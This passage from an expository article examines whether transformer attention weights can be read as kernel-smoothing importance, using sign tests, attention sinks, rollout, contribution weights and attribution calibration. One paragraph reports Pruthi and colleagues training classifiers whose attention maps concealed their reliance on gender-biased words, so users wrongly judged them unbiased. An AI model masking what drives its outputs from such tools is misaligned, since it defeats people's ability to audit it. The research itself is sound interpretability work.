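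A kernel weight has no sign either. In the forester's example, tree A has the largest weight and lowers the prediction by 7 metres, while tree C raises it by 3. The forester can tell the direction by checking whether each tree's recorded height is below or above the prediction. Hidden states have no such visible scale, so someone looking at a heat map has to guess the direction. The test therefore exposes the reading of a large weight as support, which was never part of the classical interpretation. Multiplying by the gradient helps so much because it restores the missing direction.

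Other common tests of explanations missed this problem almost entirely. Liu and colleagues found that raw attention could score well on measures of importance while violating the sign test about 40 per cent of the time. Nearly every method also got worse as they added layers to the model, though they tried this on only two datasets. They acknowledge that the test has a weakness, because a text or image with a piece missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training. To reduce this problem, they averaged over three ways of removing an item.

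### Different answers for different tasks

In 2022, Bibal and colleagues asked why these studies reached different conclusions. Part of the reason is that most researchers based their claims on one or two tasks they chose themselves, used different models around the attention layer, and had different ideas of what makes a good explanation.

The task also matters. The survey discusses work by Vashishth and colleagues, who distinguished tasks with a single text, such as judging the sentiment of a review, from tasks with two texts, such as translation or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that attention over a single text works like a gate that scales each hidden state, and that its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. In tasks with two texts, altering the weights made performance much worse, and the weights correlated with measures of importance.

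This distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle which tasks have attention weights that are safe to interpret. Answering questions about CNN articles involves two texts, and Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling the attention weights disrupted predictions on this task in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Yet the same models had a correlation of only 0.16 between attention and leave-one-out effects. A model's predictions can therefore depend heavily on its attention weights even when those weights are a poor ranking of how much each input word affects the prediction.

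People's judgements of attention can also be misleading. When Vashishth and colleagues asked people whether the three most-attended words were relevant to a prediction, the judges agreed with one another very closely. But agreement between judges measures how plausible a heat map looks, which can be far from how faithful it is. Pruthi and colleagues showed this by training classifiers on gender-biased data with a penalty for attention to words such as pronouns. The classifiers kept using those words, but they no longer stood out in the attention maps, and users wrongly took the models to be unbiased.

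That experiment is the hardest of these to reconcile with the classical reading. In the forester's problem, a tiny weight guarantees a small effect if we know the range of heights, but in Pruthi and colleagues' models, words with very little attention still drove the predictions. The models were deliberately trained to have misleading attention weights, so we can't infer how often this happens in ordinary models. The result does show that a low attention weight doesn't prove a model ignores a word.

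### Raw attention in large language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the debate's main studies mostly used classifiers rather than models that generate text. A large language model has hundreds of heads in dozens of layers, so anyone who wants a single attention score for a word must decide how to combine the heads' weights, and the usual method is to average them.

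Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested that average against ablation. They had two open language models, the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, summarise a passage or use it to answer a question. They then ablated words or sentences of the passage by hiding them from every head in every layer, and measured how much less likely the model's original response became. They scored each method by how much the response's probability fell when they hid its five top-ranked words or sentences, and by how well it predicted the effects of hiding random sets of them.

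The average attention weight did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model correctly answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. Ablation identified words related to the answer, but average attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary word. In earlier work that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, the same average came close to ablation-based methods for some models but not for others. The weights contain the relevant information, since a combination of heads fitted to ablation results worked about as well as rerunning the model many times for each new text. The plain average can lose it because heads whose weights are unrelated to the response count as much as the useful ones.

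In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) ran a test inside four language models of seven or eight billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). For each head, they ranked tokens by the average attention each token received from later positions. They then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They also removed the bottom-ranked tokens, which should do little harm if the ranking is good.

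Raw attention came last of four rankings. The other three multiplied the attention weight by a property of the value vector, such as its length, and the best also accounted for the vector's direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone left out attention sinks, which are positions (often the first token) that receive a large weight whatever they contain, because removing sinks particularly harms the rankings based on attention. Leaving them out kept the comparison from unduly disadvantaging raw attention.

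We would again expect this order from the formula for the average. Setting the value vᵢ to zero while keeping its weight changes the head's output by −αᵢvᵢ, so the size of the change is the weight times the value's length. If all the values had the same length, multiplying by length would not change a head's ranking. The improvement in all four models therefore suggests that value lengths in current language models vary enough to matter. The test compared raw attention with better-informed rankings rather than a random one, so it does not show that raw attention is useless.

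Both tests used models that are small by 2026 standards, and they covered prediction of ordinary text, arithmetic problems, summaries and question answering. Within that range, nobody has found a way to tell in advance whether a model's average attention will match the effects of ablation, so anyone who wants to use raw attention weights to show what a language model relied on has to run some ablations on that model first.

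## Where the classical reading breaks inside a transformer

Attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a prediction depends on, and the arithmetic of a transformer explains much of why. The forester measured ages and heights separately, and each height belonged to one tree. A transformer computes a word's key and value from the same vector, and in every layer after the first, that vector already contains information from other words.

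### One vector sets both the weight and the value

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analyzed a small transformer that has a single layer of attention heads and classifies texts as positive or negative. Each head takes its query q from a marker at the start of the text and averages the value vectors of all the tokens. A row of learned numbers, W_ℓ, turns each head's average into a score, and the text counts as positive if the mean score over the heads is above zero.

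Take one head, and write eₜ for the vector of token t. The head computes the token's key as kₜ = W_k eₜ and its value as vₜ = W_v eₜ, so a small change to eₜ affects the score f by two routes. The change in the value, with the weights held fixed, contributes αₜW_vᵀW_ℓᵀ to the gradient. The change in the key alters how well the token matches the query, and with it every weight in the head. Differentiating the softmax gives

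∂αₜ/∂eₜ = αₜ(1 − αₜ) W_kᵀq/√d

∂αₛ/∂eₜ = −αₛαₜ W_kᵀq/√d, for every other token s

Whatever weight token t gains, the other tokens lose in proportion to the weights they had. Multiplying each change by the matching value vector and adding up leaves αₜ(vₜ − z), where z = Σₛ αₛvₛ is the head's average. The full gradient is therefore

∇f = αₜ W_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (αₜ/√d) · W_ℓ(vₜ − z) · W_kᵀq

With several heads, it is the mean of this expression over the heads.

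The term in W_v corresponds to the sensitivity to a recorded height in the forester's problem, which is the weight. The term in vₜ − z corresponds to the sensitivity to a recorded age, wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ)(x − xᵢ)/σ². The forester can correct a height without changing the age, but a change to a token's vector generally changes both its value and its key. The effect of the change is therefore the sum of the two terms, which can have opposite signs.

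A token with a positive weight can have a negative effect on the output. Suppose every vector is a single number, and the query, all the matrices and √d equal 1. Each token's number is then both its key and its value. If a text has two tokens, 0 and 2, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The output's gradient with respect to the token at 0 is 0.12 × (1 + 0 − 1.76), or about −0.09. Raising that token from 0 to 0.1 raises its value but also takes weight away from the other token, whose value is much higher, so the output falls slightly.

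If the other token is at 1.28 instead of 2, the two changes cancel, and the token at 0 has no first-order effect on the output despite its weight of 0.22.

The readout W_ℓ can also reverse the sign. When a token's value is close to the average, vₜ − z is close to zero and only αₜW_vᵀW_ℓᵀ remains. Lopardo and colleagues point out that its entries can be negative, although αₜ is always positive. In their sentiment classification example, all seven explanation methods marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only two showed that it counted against a positive classification. Both attention-based methods, and no others, ranked "popular" as the most important word.

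Since αₜ multiplies both terms, a token with almost no weight has almost no first-order effect by this route. Lopardo and colleagues think this may partly explain why attention weights correlate with gradients. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed, which left out the term in vₜ − z.

Lopardo and colleagues analysed the same model with LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a marker for "unknown" and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts without repeated words, and a single head, the coefficient of token t is approximately

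(3/2) W_ℓ(αₜvₜ − αₕvₕ)

where αₕ and vₕ are the weight and value of the "unknown" marker in the same position. If W_ℓvₜ = 0, the token's weight drops out of the coefficient, however large it is, because the readout ignores that value.

The approximation assumes that no token dominates. The exponentiated scores must stay between fixed bounds as the context window grows, so each weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the window's length. Replacing one token then hardly changes the weights of the others. The gradient formula doesn't need this assumption and is exact for the single-layer model. It also describes one head inside a larger transformer, to first order, if we replace W_ℓ with the gradient of some later quantity. In that case it covers only the token's effect through that head, and it needs another term if the token also supplies the query.

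### Attention sinks

In large language models, a single token often dominates a head's attention weights. The weights must sum to one even when no token in the text is useful, and trained models tend to place the excess weight on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads in Llama and other widely used language models.

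The weight on such a token depends little on the token's content. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3-4B, a language model that adds no fixed marker at the start of its input, so the first token is whatever the text begins with. In one early layer, the vector at that position grew to hundreds of times its previous size. After that layer, it was nearly the same for texts from different tasks. Its key therefore points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is.

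Sinks also tend to have very short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured them in several models and found a median length between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head.

Suppose that values are single numbers and that a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero. Two other tokens have weights of 0.05 each and values of 10 and 6. The head's output is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

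| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output without it | Effect of including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −7.2 |
| A | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.32 | +0.48 |
| B | 0.05 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.53 | +0.27 |

The sink has nine tenths of the weight but adds nothing to the sum. Removing it and rescaling the other weights makes the output ten times larger, in line with the deletion formula. How much the sink matters therefore depends on whether we measure its share of the weight, its contribution to the sum or the effect of deleting it.

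The output's sensitivity to the sink's value still equals the sink's weight, 0.9. If the value rose from 0 to 1, the output would rise by 0.9, as the classical reading predicts. But training has left the value near zero, so that change doesn't occur in normal use.

The forester's smoother has nothing like this. A tree of height zero with a weight of 0.9 would produce a very low estimate, and the forester would have to believe it or reject it. In a transformer, a head output near zero leaves the running sum at that position as it was, so the head in effect abstains. For a sink whose value is zero, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes the output as

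z = (1 − α_sink) × (average of the other values, with their weights rescaled to add up to one)

The sink's weight thus controls how strongly the other tokens contribute to the head's output. This is a valid interpretation of the weight, but it differs from "how much this token counts towards the prediction".

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested whether training produces this solution when a head needs to abstain. They trained a single head to output zero for random vectors with a certain feature and to reproduce all the others. In their runs, the head learned to direct attention from the vectors with that feature to one token, whose value shrank towards zero.

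They also proved that a strong sink has to work this way if the output is to be small. Suppose that a sink's weight is at least 1 − ε, the output's length is at most δ, and no value is longer than V. The other tokens together can contribute at most εV, so

‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε)

If the sink has a weight of at least 0.9 and the output is at most a twentieth as long as the longest value vector, then the sink's value vector is at most a sixth as long as the longest one.

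Fesser and colleagues found many sinks of this kind in DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta. Setting the sinks' values to zero changed the model's final vectors very little, but giving them the value of an ordinary token was disruptive, and so was removing the attention they received. The worked example has the same pattern, with zero contribution, high sensitivity and a large effect from deletion.

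Other sinks in the same models had values of ordinary length. When many positions give such a sink a large weight, they all receive nearly the same vector, and Fesser and colleagues found that removing this shared contribution did change the final vectors. Both kinds of sink appear as the same bright stripe on a heat map, so we can't tell from the weights alone whether a sink adds almost nothing or a great deal.

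Even a short value isn't always negligible. If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value a tenth of the usual length, it contributes a vector 0.09 times the usual length, while the remaining tokens, with a total weight of 0.1, contribute at most about 0.1 times that length. If the sink's value points the opposite way, it can cancel most of their contribution. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the values of first tokens do tend to point against those of other tokens. They argue that sinks actively suppress the drift that would otherwise build up from many small weights on irrelevant words. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* also reports this opposition, but finds it slight.

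Researchers still disagree about how much information sinks carry. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists both the view that the sink is a way of doing nothing and recent evidence that it holds information about the whole input. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the small sink value as a shared bias that the head adds to its output at every position. In its tests, turning head outputs towards that bias improved the models' performance, which suggests that the direction is useful.

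The length of a sink's value also appears to matter for the model's behaviour. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise false answers from how much attention the strongest sinks received. The classifier had no information about values, but it relied most on sinks whose values were long. They caution that this is a correlation, since they did not intervene on the sinks.

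### Weights that the values cancel

A head outputs only a weighted average, so its weights affect later layers only through that average. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that for a long enough text, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same average.

Stack the value vectors of n tokens as the rows of a matrix T, and write the weights as a row a, so that the output is aT. Now add to a another row b that satisfies

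bT = 0 and Σᵢ bᵢ = 0

If the entries of b sum to zero and the values weighted by b also sum to zero, then the attention weights a + b still add up to one and give the same output as a. With n values of d_v numbers each, these conditions are at most d_v + 1 independent equations in n unknowns, so there are at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions for b. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

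In BERT, an early language model from Google, each value vector has 64 numbers. A text of 128 tokens therefore leaves at least 63 directions in which a head's attention weights could change without altering its output vector, and so without affecting anything later in the model. The alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found met a weaker condition, keeping only the prediction nearly the same.

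Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head can't produce arbitrary weights. Its scores are dot products of queries and keys, so the table of scores for all pairs of positions has a rank of at most the key length, which is also 64 in the standard design. For each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative sets of weights. In every case, the scores needed to produce those weights had a higher rank than the head could reach.

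The objection can also be made for a single position. If the keys and values stay fixed, only a different query can produce different weights. The query and the output each have 64 numbers, so keeping the output the same means solving 64 equations in 64 unknowns. In general, any small change to the query therefore changes the output, although a distant query might give the same output.

Bhardwaj and colleagues built their alternatives at random, so their experiment does not rule out carefully chosen ones, and they accept that attention weights may still not be unique. They recommend shorter keys, which further restrict the available weights. Shortening the keys did not harm accuracy in their small classifiers. On film reviews, the standard design scored 0.884 with keys of one number and 0.803 with keys of 64 numbers. They suspect that harder tasks would need longer keys.

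Alternative weights exist, but the weights that a head actually used are still the exact sensitivities of its output to its values, as with the forester's swapped weights.

Brunner and colleagues proposed to remove the ambiguity by splitting the weights into a part that the values cancel and a part at right angles to it, and they call the second part effective attention. On Wikipedia passages, the correlation between effective and raw attention fell as the passages got longer. In BERT's middle layers, heads put a lot of raw attention on the token that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared from the effective attention. The method automatically removes sinks whose value is zero, because such tokens always have an effective weight of zero.

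But effective attention does not keep the classical meaning of the weights. The forester's three trees, with heights of 10, 10 and 40 metres and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, have effective weights of about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.29, which give the same prediction of 13 metres. The effective weights depend on how close the trees are only through the prediction, so trees A and B, which have the same height, get the same effective weight although A is much closer. They also don't measure how sensitive the prediction is to each height, because raising tree A by 1 metre still raises the prediction by 0.7 metres, not 0.07. Calling them the part of the weights that affects the output is correct only while the values stay fixed.

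### What a position stands for

After the first layer, the vector at each position no longer stands cleanly for the word at that position. Each layer adds information from other positions, so in layer 12 a weight on position 5 is a weight on a mixture that the previous eleven layers built there. The forester faced the same problem when an assistant smoothed the records, because tree C then contributed through tree A's entry.

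Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT, which has 12 layers. For the vector at each position, they used the length of the gradient to measure its sensitivity to every input word, then expressed each sensitivity as a share of the total. They ran this on 408 examples from a collection of sentence pairs, averaging 58 tokens per example.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where another word had a larger share |
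|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Neighbouring words contributed most to the mixing in every layer, though distant words contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. These shares describe responses to very small changes, and adding up gradient lengths ignores their directions, so "10.7 per cent" does not mean that a tenth of the vector is the original word. Still, by the end of the model, a typical vector is far more sensitive to the rest of the text than to the word at its position.

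Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to turn each final-layer vector back into the vector of its input word, then looked for the nearest word in the same sentence. This identified the right word 93 per cent of the time. A vector can evidently keep a recognisable trace of its word even when most of what changes it comes from elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable to label a position with its word to show where the vector came from, but not to treat the weight on that position as the weight on the word, because the word also reaches the output through other positions, and other words reach the output through this position.

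Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed to keep track of these routes with a method they call attention rollout. Since each layer adds the output of attention to the vector already there, they give the existing vector and the attention output equal shares, and replace the matrix of attention weights W in every layer by

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix. They then multiply the matrices of successive layers. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) puts it in its description of the method, this multiplies the weights along each path from an input word to a later vector and adds up all the paths.

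Suppose a text has two words. In layer 1, position 1 gives 0.1 of its attention to itself and 0.9 to position 2, while position 2 gives all its attention to itself. In layer 2, position 1 gives 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to position 2. After the adjustment for the existing vectors, position 1 has shares of 0.55 and 0.45 in layer 1, and 0.95 and 0.05 in layer 2. The second word's share in position 1 is then 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.48, much more than its raw layer 2 weight of 0.1 suggests.

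Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between this change and the attention the model's classification token gave to each word. It also includes attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow they allow.

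| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention does well in the first layer, where each vector still represents only its own word and position, but fails as soon as mixing begins. Rollout reaches a correlation of 0.71 by the last layer using only the attention weights. This is good evidence that mixing was a large part of the problem in this model, although the results varied widely between sentences. On a larger model trained to judge film reviews, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

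Rollout corrects for mixing but applies the classical reading at every step. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions, so it ignores the size and direction of the values. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions, and they warn that rollout favours the earliest tokens in models with a mask, which include most of today's language models.

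Sinks make that bias severe. If every position gave the first token a weight of 0.9 in each of 12 layers, the share that rollout assigns to all the other tokens would be multiplied by 0.55 at each layer. After the last layer, rollout would attribute 99.9 per cent of the information to the first token, even if that token's value were zero in every layer, so that it contributed nothing.

### Closeness in a learned kernel

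The remaining part of the classical reading is closeness. The forester's kernel gives a tree a high score because its age is similar to the new tree's age. In a transformer, the score between a token with vector u and a token with vector v is

uᵀ W_qᵀ W_k v / √d

and training chooses both matrices. A head that resolves pronouns gives "Harvey" a high score for the query from "he" because the pairing is useful, and the two words need not resemble each other in any other way. The head that Fesser and colleagues trained to abstain is a more extreme case. Its matrices had developed one dominant direction, which picked out the queries with the triggering feature and matched them to the sink. A high score there meant "output nothing for this one", and the kernel worked as a switch.

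One might still hope to define closeness by the vectors themselves, and call two tokens similar if their vectors point the same way. Shalizi gives a short argument against this. Write W for the product W_qᵀW_k, and let R be any invertible matrix. Replace every token vector x by Rx, and replace W by (R⁻¹)ᵀWR⁻¹. The score of every pair is then

(Ru)ᵀ (R⁻¹)ᵀ W R⁻¹ (Rv) = uᵀWv

exactly as before. Since training sets the token vectors together with the matrices, the data can't favour one version over another that makes the same predictions.

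R can change the vectors drastically. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. A suitable R turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. With the compensating change to W, the head still gives every pair of tokens the same score as before. In a whole transformer, all the other matrices that read or write these vectors must also change to compensate, and the normalisation steps rule out some choices of R. The remaining choices still include changes of coordinates that leave individual entries of a vector with no fixed meaning.

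Even the distance between a query and a key depends on such a choice. In the standard design, doubling all of a head's queries and halving all its keys leaves every dot product unchanged. In the earlier example, the query was (1, 0), the short key (1, 0) and the long key (3, 0), so the short key coincided with the query. After the change, the query is (2, 0) and the keys are (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), so the long key is nearer. The attention weights are the same in both versions, so the head's behaviour cannot determine which key is closer to the query. Designs that normalise queries and keys after multiplying by the matrices remove this particular freedom.

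Shalizi rightly calls the lack of uniqueness bad news for interpreting the parameters, but it doesn't affect the attention weights. Every equivalent version of the model gives each pair of tokens the same score, and therefore the same weight. Brunner and colleagues' result is different because it involves different weights that produce the same output. If a head gives "Harvey" a weight of 0.6, that remains true under any change of coordinates. But claiming that it does so because "Harvey" is similar to the query word requires evidence about which pairs the head scores highly across many texts, since the geometry of the vectors isn't enough on its own.

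## The view that the reading can be earned

An attention weight can be the exact sensitivity of a head's output and still mislead someone who wants to know which words a prediction depends on. A third view of the exact identity is that the formula doesn't guarantee the classical reading, but nothing about transformers rules it out. On this view, the reading holds wherever somebody has restored the conditions that make it valid in the forester's problem, or has tested its predictions and found them correct.

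This view is mostly implicit in the work that followed the 2019 criticism. Some researchers corrected the attention weight for what it leaves out, some calibrated it against ablations, and some rebuilt a model so that it ends in a kernel average.

### Correcting the weight

The forester can compare weights directly because every height is in metres. Value vectors differ in length, so two tokens with equal weights can add very different amounts to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring how much each token adds. They multiply token j's value vector by the head's part of the output matrix to get a vector uⱼ. The head then adds Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ to the running sum at a position, and their measure for token j is the length of its term, αⱼ‖uⱼ‖.

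For the forester's three trees, the amounts are 7, 2 and 4 metres. Tree C now ranks above tree B, as it did when the forester removed the trees one at a time. But if all three trees were 10 metres tall, the amounts would be 7, 2 and 1, although removing any one tree would leave the average unchanged. This is because the amounts are measured from zero, while the deletion formula measures from the average. Zero makes more sense as a reference in a transformer than in a forest, because a head that adds zero leaves the running sum unchanged.

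Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths of the vectors uⱼ had a standard deviation of about 22 per cent of their mean. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put large weights on the token that separates passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. This was because the separator's largest weights tended to fall on its shortest vectors, which kept the amount added small. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, though their attention weights were about the same.

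They then returned to translation, where the case for reading attention weights began. They trained a transformer to translate German into English, matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest amount, and compared the matches with human alignments. The table gives the alignment error rate in per cent for the best layer (lower is better).

| Score used | Matched to the word about to be produced | Matched to the word just read in |
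|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weight × length | 41.4 | 25.0 |

The correction helps in both columns, and 25.0 is better than the 28.4 from fast_align, a standard statistical alignment tool. But the choice of column matters more. When the system has just read the "a" it produced and is about to produce "student", its early layers attend to "ein", the German for "a". A heat map that labels those weights with "student" is one word off.

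Someone without human alignments would also need a way to find the right layer. When the words were matched as in the second column, the layer with the largest average amount was the best one. The same rule gave an error rate of 83.0 when the words were matched as in the first column.

Length ignores direction, and two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore measure how much of each token's term lies along the output o, where o = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ. The contribution weight of token j is

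cⱼ = (αⱼuⱼ · o)/‖o‖² = αⱼ × (‖uⱼ‖/‖o‖) × cos(uⱼ, o)

These weights add up to one, like attention weights, but a token whose contribution opposes the output gets a negative weight. Suppose a head attends to three tokens and outputs (0.7, 0.6).

| Token | Attention weight | Vector uⱼ | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.3 | (−1, 0) | 0.3 | −0.25 |
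| C | 0.2 | (0, 3) | 0.6 | 0.42 |

Token B has more attention than token C, but its contribution opposes the output. For a whole layer, o is the sum over all heads, and the contribution weights add up to one across all heads and tokens. A head that adds little to the layer's output therefore gets little of the total weight, however concentrated its attention is.

In the removal tests on four language models, accounting for direction produced the largest single improvement. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from benchmarks such as MMLU and BoolQ while they removed the lowest-ranked tokens. The model kept its original accuracy through more removals when they ranked tokens by contribution weight than when they ranked them by attention.

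They also calculated that, for tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explains 45 per cent of the variation in contribution weights, its product with relative length 58 per cent, and its product with the cosine 83 per cent. For the first token, the usual attention sink, the attention weight explains only 8 per cent. Because these figures compare contribution weights with their own factors, they are not evidence that contribution weights are faithful, but they do show how little one can infer about a token's contribution from its attention weight.

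On average, the first token receives 0.71 of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and has a contribution weight of 0.14. Cunningham and Muça Cirone write that, in every model they measured, including direction reduces the first token's share further than length alone does. But in their smallest model, which has one billion parameters, including direction raises the share from 0.15 with length alone to 0.24.

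Their argument that sinks suppress drift also starts from the direction of vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors of ordinary tokens have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another and about −0.2 with the first token's vector. To test whether this opposition matters, they gradually shrank the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30, and the model's predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse. This sink's value evidently affects the predictions, whereas Fesser and colleagues could set the values of some sinks in DINOv2 to zero with little effect.

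A further argument of theirs is weaker. If a sink has weight α, they approximate the length of the head's output by

‖o‖² ≈ α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

where s is the length of the sink's vector, κ the length of the average of the others, and γ the dot product of the two. With s = 0.3, κ = 1 and a cosine of −0.2, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.88, not at 1. They attribute this minimum to the sink's opposition to the other tokens. But a sink vector at right angles to the others would also give a minimum below 1, at 0.92. The measured cosines and the shrinking experiment are better evidence.

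A token with a contribution weight near zero may still be indispensable. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, ranking tokens by attention broke the models immediately because it put the sinks first. Ranking by contribution weight did much better. But Qwen3-8B has several sinks, which most of the measures rank as unimportant, and it deteriorated early when they removed the lowest-ranked tokens.

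Contribution weights therefore restore one of the forester's conditions, a common unit, because they give each position's share of a layer's output. But each position still represents a mixture of words, and the layer's output still goes through further computation before the prediction.

### Calibrating the weight

Cohen-Wang and colleagues left the weights as they were and learned which heads to trust. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), scores the sources in a prompt, which may be words or sentences, by how much the model's response depends on them. The score of source i is

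τᵢ = Σₕ θₕAₕᵢ

Here Aₕᵢ is head h's attention to the source, averaged over the words of the response, and θₕ is that head's coefficient. Setting all the coefficients equal gives the plain average across heads.

To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 example prompts with the model's responses and made 32 random ablations of each prompt, hiding each source with probability one half. For each ablation, they recorded how likely the original response remained. They then fitted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the total score of the visible sources and the log-odds of the response. This total is a surrogate model, a simple formula used in place of the language model to predict the effect of an ablation.

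Suppose a passage has three sentences and the model has two heads. One head gives the sentences 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 of its attention, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The plain average is 0.35, 0.1 and 0.4, so the third sentence ranks highest. If ablations show that responses depend on what the first head attends to, the fit might give the heads coefficients of 1 and 0.1. The scores are then 0.61, 0.11 and 0.17, and the first sentence ranks highest.

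Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. If the log-probability falls from −3 to −10 without the top five sentences, the top-5 drop is 7. The linear datamodeling score, which also covers the other sources, is the rank correlation between the actual likelihood of the response and the likelihood predicted from the scores, over many random ablations. It equals 1 when the scores rank all the ablations correctly.

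AT2 was compared mainly with direct ablation, which fits a separate surrogate model for each response, using 32 to 256 ablations of that response's prompt. Across four sets of summaries and questions, AT2 did about as well as direct ablation with many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. The coefficients also worked on tasks they were not fitted to. AT2 gave similar results when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to trace a small reasoning model's answers back to steps in its written reasoning.

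They also used the scores to select passages in the Hotpot QA collection, where each question comes with several passages, of which only two are relevant. The models answered better with only the passages that had the highest AT2 scores than with all of them, and better than with passages chosen by average attention or by 32 direct ablations.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports linear datamodeling scores for direct ablation itself. On two sets of questions, the scores were 0.83 and 0.89 for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and 0.84 and 0.94 for Qwen3-8B. The paper also warns that both measures tend to favour methods based on removing sources. This applies to AT2, whose coefficients come from the same kind of ablation that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to evaluate it. Ablation is the right test if an "important" sentence is one without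 which the response would have been less likely, but it is less informative about other meanings of the word.

The scores get their meaning from the ablations, not from the kernel identity. The fit uses neither the fact that a head computes an average nor the values being averaged. A coefficient can be zero or negative, which would make no sense if every head's weights already measured importance. Any numbers that predicted the effects of ablation equally well would support the same interpretation, even if they came from a formula unrelated to kernel smoothing.

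The calibration must be refitted for each language model, because the heads with large coefficients cluster in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread over all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The scores also leave out interactions. If two sentences state the same fact, hiding just one may not change the answer even though hiding both does, and a sum of separate scores can't represent that. As another limit, Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both, although it produces only one.

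### Building the conditions in

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* describes KernelICL, a modified version of TabICL, a transformer for tables. Given a table of labelled rows, such as patients with and without diabetes, TabICL predicts the label of a new row without further training. It turns each row into a vector, called an embedding, and a small neural network converts the new row's embedding into a prediction. KernelICL replaces that network with a Nadaraya-Watson average of the labels in the table.

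This restores most of the forester's conditions. The labels are given, each belongs to one row, they are in the same units as the prediction, and the average is the final output.

KernelICL's developers distinguish four levels of interpretability, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | TabICL with its usual last network |
| 1 | The prediction is a weighted average of the labels | Attention over rows, with separate query and key embeddings |
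| 2 | The new row and the labelled rows share one embedding function | KernelICL with a dot-product kernel |
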